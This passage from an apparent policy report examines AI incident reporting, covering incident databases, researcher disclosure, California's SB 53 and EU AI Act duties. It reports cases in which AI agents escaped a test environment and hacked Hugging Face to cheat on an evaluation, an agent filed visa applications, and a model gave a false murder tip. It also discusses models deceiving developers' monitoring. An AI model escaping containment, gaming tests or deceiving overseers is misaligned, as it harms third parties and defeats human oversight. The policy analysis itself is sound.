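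That advice is realistic about how companies behave and would probably make products safer. But the pharmacy's competitors wouldn't learn about the syrup problem, and the father would have no evidence if his daughter had been hurt. As a modest alternative, the AI Incident Database provides a form that an organisation involved in an incident can use to publish its own account.

### Why the counts rise with press attention

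A collection built from news reports includes only the harms that the press covered. If AI causes 1,000 harmful events in a year and the press covers 10% of them, the collection gains 100 entries. If the press covers 15% the next year, the collection gains 150 entries, a rise of 50%, even though the number of harmful events hasn't changed.

Reported incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to TIME, which drew on the AI Incident Database and attributed part of the rise to greater media coverage. The growth could reflect more harm, more people reporting it, or both. Harm probably increased at least somewhat, since chatbots and image generators spread very quickly in those years, but the size of the increase can't be determined from the number of reports.

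Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, compared with 109 in his previous roundup, which covered February to April. This 36% increase may partly reflect how he searched. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents he grouped under political influence came from Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

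His search also added cases that the international press had largely ignored, which made the database more complete but less suitable for measuring trends. Trends are also harder to measure because the same batch includes older events, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in which Maryland police had allegedly relied on face recognition.

The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news, and reports that incidents have fallen as a share. This helps if newspapers are covering every AI topic more than before, but it misleads if the added stories are mostly about share prices and product launches. For example, if AI events in the news tripled from 10,000 to 30,000 while reported incidents doubled from 300 to 600, the share would fall from 3% to 2%.

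Failure rates would be better calculated against the amount of use, such as miles driven by robotaxis or doses recommended by pharmacy chatbots. Companies hold most of those figures. Until they publish them, collections of news reports are more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen and for finding examples to test against than for estimating how common it is.

### Reports from outside researchers

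Researchers often look for flaws before anyone is hurt, so there is no injury for a newspaper to report. Their methods may also break a company's rules. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service can prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, both ordinary research methods.

In March 2025, they and 32 co-authors from universities, companies and non-profits proposed three remedies. Researchers would use the standard report described above. Developers would open proper reporting channels and promise not to take legal action against anyone who followed their testing rules (a "safe harbour"). A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, hosts and application builders, and to the public after a delay.

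The argument for a shared centre is that different companies' models often have the same flaws. A prompt that defeats one company's model will often defeat another's, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed. Shared flaws also make it hard to decide how long the centre should wait before publishing. If it publishes too early, attackers can use the flaw on every system that has not been repaired, but if it waits for the slowest company, users go on relying on a product that the centre knows to be faulty.

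The standard report has progressed furthest. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, then built FLARE-AI, a free website for reporting AI flaws. It requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only the relevant ones. The first questions determine whether the problem is a "vulnerability" or an "incident", so the reporter doesn't have to know. The website then produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it.

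Reports that an image generator produces sexual images of children need special treatment, because a researcher who keeps one of the images as proof may be committing a crime, whatever the motive. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it. Zhu and colleagues describe the handling of such material as a critical gap in many current systems.

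When FLARE-AI opened on 1 July 2026, it was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff will review reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue the CVE numbers that security teams use to track flaws. That would cover much of the proposed centre's work on security problems, but it is less clear who would do the same for other problems, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

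FLARE-AI has thus only partly reached the operating stage. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Carnegie Mellon University mentions a company fixing a product because of a FLARE-AI report.

Legal protection has moved more slowly. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects security researchers with companies that want their systems tested, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It protects researchers only if the company whose system they are testing adopts it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper writes from experience that developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security channels, so existing protection may not clearly cover jailbreak research. He adds that non-disclosure agreements can stop researchers from publishing, and that developers have an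 incentive to play down what researchers find. Researchers have an incentive to exaggerate, because frightening results attract more attention. This is one reason to have someone independent judge how severe a finding is.

### The example of medical devices

A much older reporting system covers medical devices, including those that use AI. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. AI chatbots have no equivalent system.

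In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues published the first systematic assessment of how well the reporting system works for medical devices with AI functions. They studied the reports on about 950 such devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system was not good enough to assess whether the devices were safe and effective.

The reporting form suits a device that breaks. If a catheter cracks, the hospital can give its serial and lot numbers and send back the pieces, and the manufacturer can find out whether the rest of the batch is weak. AI software can get worse without any part breaking, which leaves the hospital with nothing to send back. Engineers call such a decline drift. For example, a hospital that uses AI software to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays might buy a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the software might begin to miss 12%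 of cases instead of 6%.

A single doctor would also have little to report. As with the triage tool, the fault shows up only in the error rate across many cases, and the form covers one event. To find the fault, someone would need the software version, scanner type and outcome for every case, including those the software got right.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI-enabled devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes in performance. The request changed no rules, but it suggests that the agency sees a need for continuous measurement alongside individual reports.

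Reports of single events are still valuable when the harm is sudden and severe. Atherton's batch includes an allegation that an AI-enabled navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023. The AI Incident Database added it three years later.

### Reporting beyond the largest models

Governments have begun to open their own reporting channels. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, and it creates an office, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls DIGIT, that must let the public report them too. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This is short enough for an ordinary person to complete, but DIGIT could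 seldom reproduce a fault without a model version or the exact request, so it would be wise to ask for both as optional details.

DIGIT probably couldn't help the father with the syrup, because the law covers only critical harm from frontier models, which it defines by the computing power and money used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, objects to this limit, arguing that risk depends more on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A small model with access to a company's payments can do more damage than a large one used only to write poems.

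Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto experiment from June 2026, which showed that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm using a model on their own machines, the first evidence would come from victims and the companies that host the victims' systems. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain.

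They also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. This is a strong claim about a whole class of models, but even a weaker version would be a good reason to collect accounts from people who saw what a system did, instead of relying on the system's own explanation.

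Matias and Zhang believe that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They also recommend making reports easier to file, setting strong rules on conflicts of interest, and agreeing standards for both the first report and the later analysis. The standards matter most if New York widens its scope, because DIGIT would then receive many more reports, of very mixed quality, and would need a way to compare them. McGregor would start with only security incidents, because governments already know how to collect those reports and companies object less. His approach is politically easier, but it would leave out the wrong dose and the false medical record.

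In January 2026 the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national database of AI safety failures, biased results, security breaches and misuse (Aryan, 2026, *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents*). Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would contribute reports. The office wants to use them to detect trends, classify risks specific to India, direct audits and refine the rules.

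The database was still at the first stage of adoption, a recommendation in a white paper. If the government builds it and accepts reports in India's many languages, the database could record harms that the English-language press never covers, as Atherton's search did for Kosovo.

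## Setting incident-reporting rules in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have gone beyond voluntary reporting and require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It was the only one of the three states' laws to have a real test that year. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and California officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting.

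### What a reporting rule has to settle

Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to make the choices in the table. The last column shows how SB 53 handles each one, based on the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Choice | Other possible answers | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Cloud hosts, deployers, victims | Any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Members of the public may report too |
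| Which events count | Any breach of the developer's own limits | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
| Whether near misses count | Yes, or only as voluntary reports | No general duty |
| When the clock starts | When the event happens, or at the first suspicion | At discovery. The developer then has 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Who receives the report | A federal agency, an independent investigator, the public | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
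| What stays confidential | Nothing, or only trade secrets | The reports themselves. The Office produces anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| What happens to those who don't report | Criminal charges, loss of a licence, nothing | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The choice of events matters most, because an event outside the definition never reaches the other rules. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

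- *Compromised weights.* Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- *Catastrophic harm.* Harm results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.
- *Loss of control.* A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception.* A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

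A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

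Deception is the only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed. This makes the 24-hour deadline weaker than it looks. Suppose a model escapes on Monday and gets into the controls of a water-treatment plant, where it could poison people on Wednesday. Unless the model deceived its developer, the escape is not yet a critical safety incident, and SB 53 does not require the developer to notify anyone on Monday. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but a rule meant to give early warning shouldn't depend on companies choosing to do so.

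The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Claude's false murder tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and none of those days would have counted towards the deadline even if the law had covered the incident.

The report can be very short. SB 53 requires the same four items as New York's RAISE Act, including the date and a short description of the incident. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, hand over logs or describe a fix, though it may file an amended report when it learns more.

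#### What outsiders will learn

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the Office or the Attorney General can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an anonymised summary each year for the legislature and the governor. Keeping the summary anonymous is hard because so few companies train models of this size. If only one incident qualified in a year and it involved deaths, readers could easily work out which company was responsible. A summary that lists no incidents could also mislead readers, because an AI system could break into a dozen companies without hurting anyone and the break-ins might not be counted.

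The Office also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could warn officials about a model the public doesn't know about, but they rely on the developer's own assessment.

#### Employees who speak up

Because the state relies on developers to report themselves, SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. A developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against the employee for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel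 and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test network might be the first to see an agent break out, but may not be covered. Employees who are not covered keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The new protections apply to disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to disclosures to journalists. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought.

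#### Penalties

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from a "large" frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under the law.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared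 with 15 days in California. The office also said penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's, but KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls SB 315 the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Auditors could make reporting more reliable, since one with access to a developer's logs might find an incident that the developer had missed or decided not to mention.

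The three laws did little to help the legislators who wrote them when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. In September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves and have third parties verify it. They said they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's rule

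The breach happened during an internal evaluation of models' hacking skills. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), the models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, then used credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. SB 53 does not exclude testing as such, so whether the breach is reportable depends on the law's four definitions.

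The law covers compromised weights only if they belong to a frontier model and the intrusion leads to death or injury. Hugging Face stores many models, so an intruder there might well reach some weights, but there were no reports of death or injury.

*Catastrophic harm.* The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the harm did not reach the required scale. It would be a strained reading of the law to count a small loss on the grounds that the event might have caused a large enough one, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss has hardly "materialized" if the actual loss was far smaller.

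*Loss of control.* OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. The law requires that this cause death or bodily injury, and it didn't.

The deception category comes closest to applying, because it requires no harm. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. A model that can break into a real company unaided also arguably demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear that the agents deceived their developer. Escaping through an unknown software flaw is more like evasion than deception, and the agents used the credentials to deceive Hugging Face, not OpenAI. However, they stole the information to pass off a false test result as real, which would have deceived OpenAI. But a false score would also have to count as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring",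 which is debatable.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) and the think tank GovAI both report that California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. CalMatters says the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. That account covers three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident but omits deception, under which a lawyer could reasonably have argued that the breach should be reported.

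A duty to report would have changed little in this case. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, so its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August at the latest, and its public statement already contained more than the four items California requires. The law's gap matters more for unannounced incidents. Matias and Zhang point out that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Anthropic's 20 visa applications and false murder tip also came from testing and injured nobody, so they too would probably have fallen outside the law.

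### Proposals to widen the rule

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI reports that the company wanted the law to explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass other organisations' security and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, including against a model's attempts to bypass internal controls. A duty to monitor would partly remedy the weakness of a reporting deadline that starts at discovery, because companies required to look for incidents are more likely to find them.

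A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter about fragmented regulation and asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones. By 2026 it was describing compatible state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. Its August request would have applied to its competitors as well, so it may have put OpenAI at relatively little disadvantage. The request still weakens the objection that such duties are unworkable, because OpenAI would have to carry them out itself.

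*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining incidents by developers' safety claims instead of by deaths. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would set out a "national security case" with claims about why the model is safe, and any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its test environments would contain the model, an escape would count even if the model did nothing outside. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could demand the information it needed to find the cause. However, a company that promised very little in its case would have very little to report, so the agency would need the power to reject vague claims.

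#### GovAI's recommendations

On 18 September, Zaheed Kara proposed seven changes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief on the state and European Union rules. He noted that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that AI agents had breached. The table compares his recommendations with SB 53.

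| Recommendation | What SB 53 has |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | No general duty |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Includes them in principle, but exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports, with no requirement for an outside investigation |
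| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Nothing |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | A duty to keep the originals of redacted safety documents for five years, but no rule about logs |
| Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports | Exemption from public-records requests, but no protection from lawsuits |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | An anonymised annual summary |

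The recommendations depend on each other. A duty to report near misses would bring in many more reports, but investigators could do little with them if the developer had deleted its logs. Hugging Face could report a strange intrusion to California, but it might not know that an AI developer was responsible unless it had a way to trace the agents.

A broad rule would burden the Office of Emergency Services as well as companies. If a developer runs a million tests and one in 10,000 produces something that could be called a near miss, that developer alone would have to file 100 reports. The definition in the October federal guidance would exclude some of these, but someone would still have to check each of the 100 cases against it.

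#### Carnegie's study

Carnegie's study, published on 10 November, is mainly about how to carry out the existing law. Singer and colleagues argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench bad policies but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

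They say that how the state sorts incoming incident information is one of the early decisions that will shape the system for years. They also accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a fair defence of the law's purpose. The law's main difficulty is that it was meant to produce evidence but did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, that year's best-known incident.

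Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but their new jobs are relevant when judging the study's confidence in cooperation between companies and the state.

#### California's official recommendations

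In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters reported. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that signing only the narrower one was a mistake.

California's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

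According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors could matter a great deal because many of the people who run tests for AI companies work for outside firms.

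The shorter deadline would not lead to earlier discovery. If the murder tip had been reportable, a 48-hour limit would have cut the total delay only from 81 days to 74. To shorten the delay further, California would need rules on monitoring or on searching old test records.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the plan would require the state's Office of Emergency Services to investigate after each shutdown order and update its safety guidance. A developer that stopped its own agents would presumably avoid the order and the investigation. However, independent verification organisations would give state regulators unredacted findings from their continuing assessments, which might reveal incidents the developer had not reported.

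The recommendations are not binding and need legislation to take effect. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. In November the wider reporting duty was still at the first stage of adoption, though it had unusually strong political support.

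SB 53's own update process wouldn't have solved this problem. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The federal position

According to people who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), the Trump administration was working in early September on a framework for the most powerful models that had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents before a model's release. The White House kept the framework secret, and the few companies involved were largely relying on their memory of its contents.

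The US position became stricter in October. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The report did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

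A demand that developers report incidents "immediately" specifies how quickly they must report, but not whether near misses count, or whether the reporting period starts when an engineer becomes suspicious or when the company's lawyers are sure.

At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer notes that the task force is also looking at jailbreaks, so its scope is broader than that of the guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting. That guidance set up voluntary channels for companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Michael's department is well equipped to handle secret information, but a process it runs may be less likely to produce public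 statistics.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. On 17 October he cited the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force had already told companies they "must" disclose incidents, but it was still deciding whether to recommend a rule requiring them to do so. Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

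Members of Congress have introduced several bills:

- Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.
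- Another bill that Lieu's office describes would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of potential catastrophic-risk incidents, with duties that vary by the size of the developer.

Unlike SB 53, Moran's proposal would require a company to report a dangerous capability even if the model had never used it.

#### Whether federal rules will replace state law

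On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI and sought a single national policy. Broadband Breakfast described the order as a threat to SB 53. Wiener called it "outrageous" to tell states not to regulate while doing nothing at the federal level, and suggested his law would make a good national standard.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress wrote a uniform national standard as a minimum, California could keep a 48-hour deadline alongside a longer federal one, but if the standard replaced state rules, the state's November recommendations on reporting could become irrelevant.

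SB 53 also offers a way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it violates state law if it fails to meet them. Designated federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could in principle become binding on companies that choose to follow it.

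### Protecting companies that report

The fear of lawsuits that McGregor blamed for companies' silence also applies to official reports, because a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer observes. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but has no clause that prevents their use in court against the company that filed them. A safe harbour for incident reports would give companies some protection against such use in return for prompt disclosure.

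Simple arithmetic shows why a company might keep quiet without one. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that it would have to report, and nobody outside knows about it. Reporting would cost the company an amount L in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, and then it pays L plus a $1 million penalty. On average, silence is cheaper if

0.1 × (L + $1 million) < L,

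which is true whenever L is above about $111,000. A single serious lawsuit could easily cost more than that. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the break-even point would rise to $1 million, and at 90% it would be $9 million. Whistleblower protection and traceable agents both make exposure more likely, so they make honesty cheaper even if the penalty stays the same.

A safe harbour instead reduces the cost of reporting. If it cut that cost by 90%, reporting would cost $100,000 less than staying silent, however large L was. A rule has to work for companies that are tempted not to report, even though many would report anyway because they also care about safety and their reputations.

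The same protection also weakens a developer's financial incentive to prevent incidents. If an escape from a test environment would cost a developer $5 million, the developer has good reason to spend $1 million to prevent one. It has much less reason to do so if it could report the escape and pay only $500,000. Safe harbours may also prevent lawsuits that would uncover facts missing from a company's own account. A court can compel a company to produce internal documents, which the Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do under SB 53. In the week of California's recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported.

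Clayton's position is close to Bonta's, although they serve rival administrations. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". A broad safe harbour would be hard to reconcile with that view.

Aviation's incident-reporting system encourages candour while preserving some accountability. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have used NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and close calls in confidence. The reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish the people who file them, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes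 or deliberate violations.

Aviation's voluntary reporting system would be harder to copy for AI developers. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so one who reports straying off course can stay anonymous, but a report about an agent that filed visa applications would point to a handful of companies. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they might die in one, while a developer can save money by building a weaker test environment and let someone else suffer the consequences. The FAA can use radar and accident investigators to find what pilots don't report, but state officials have no comparable way to observe a company's internal tests. This makes honest voluntary reports more valuable in AI, but it also makes dishonest ones harder to catch.

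These differences favour a narrow safe harbour, piloted first, as GovAI suggests. It could cover near misses and incidents that harmed nobody, provided that the company reported promptly, preserved its logs and told everyone affected. A court could not use the report against the company, but could still obtain the logs and other evidence behind it. Anthropic's visa applications might qualify because they did no known damage, but the Hugging Face break-in would not, because it compromised another company's systems. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether an event had caused harm, since a company that wanted protection would have an incentive to call a break-in a near miss.

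## Monitoring and reporting duties in the European Union and other countries

The European Union's AI Act is broader than the US state laws because it covers ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software, as well as the most capable models. One set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, and a separate set applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As of December 2026, only the duties for general-purpose models had taken effect.

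### High-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. AI in a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028.

Three articles set out who monitors a high-risk system and who reports its failures:

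- *Article 72* is for the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, from deployers or other sources, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It also has to write a monitoring plan. The article sets no sampling rate or maximum error rate.
- *Article 26* is for the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities.
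- *Article 73* requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred.

The postponement formally covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, which also contains Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but they have no systems to apply to until the classification takes effect.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The table shows the reporting deadlines under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

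| Serious incident | Days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| "Widespread infringement", roughly the same unlawful harm in several countries | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. As in California, the reporting period starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. But Article 72 requires the provider to look for problems, so a provider that avoided looking would violate that article.

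### A hiring tool that rejects mothers

Suppose that in 2028 a parcel company in Belgium uses a recruitment tool from a Danish firm. The tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, so it rejects many women who took long parental leave.

On Monday 6 March, the parcel company's staff read a batch of applications by hand in a regular check. They find 60 men and 60 women who were fully qualified. The tool had rejected 15 of the men (25%) and 33 of the women (55%). If it had treated both groups alike, a gap this large would have arisen by chance far less than one time in a hundred. The company stops using the tool and informs the Danish firm and the Belgian authority.

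On Tuesday 7 March, the Danish firm replies. If it had not replied within 24 hours, the parcel company would have had to take over the provider's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft guidance.

On Friday 10 March, the Danish firm runs the same applications with and without an 11-month gap and finds that the gap causes the rejections. It now has to report immediately. The final deadline would have been 21 March, counting from the parcel company's discovery, or 22 March, counting from when the Danish firm heard about it. Under Article 73, the period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so a careful provider would use the earlier date.

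By Friday 17 March, the Belgian authority must take appropriate measures, notify the Commission, and inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

Meanwhile the Danish firm has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the tool. Article 73 requires it to tell the authorities before it changes the tool during the investigation, for example by retraining it, in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

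If employers in Spain and Poland use the same tool with the same result, the case may count as a widespread infringement. The deadline would then be 8 or 9 March, before the Danish firm had finished its experiment. The firm could meet that deadline only if its monitoring under Article 72 already combined results from all its customers, or if it sent an incomplete report based on suspicion.

A breach of fundamental rights is also harder to recognise than a death. European equality law allows an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages women if the justification is good enough, and the Danish firm could argue that recent experience matters for the job. A court might take years to decide. The provider has to report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident, but this test doesn't settle whether the result was unlawful. DLA Piper notes that industry has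 criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

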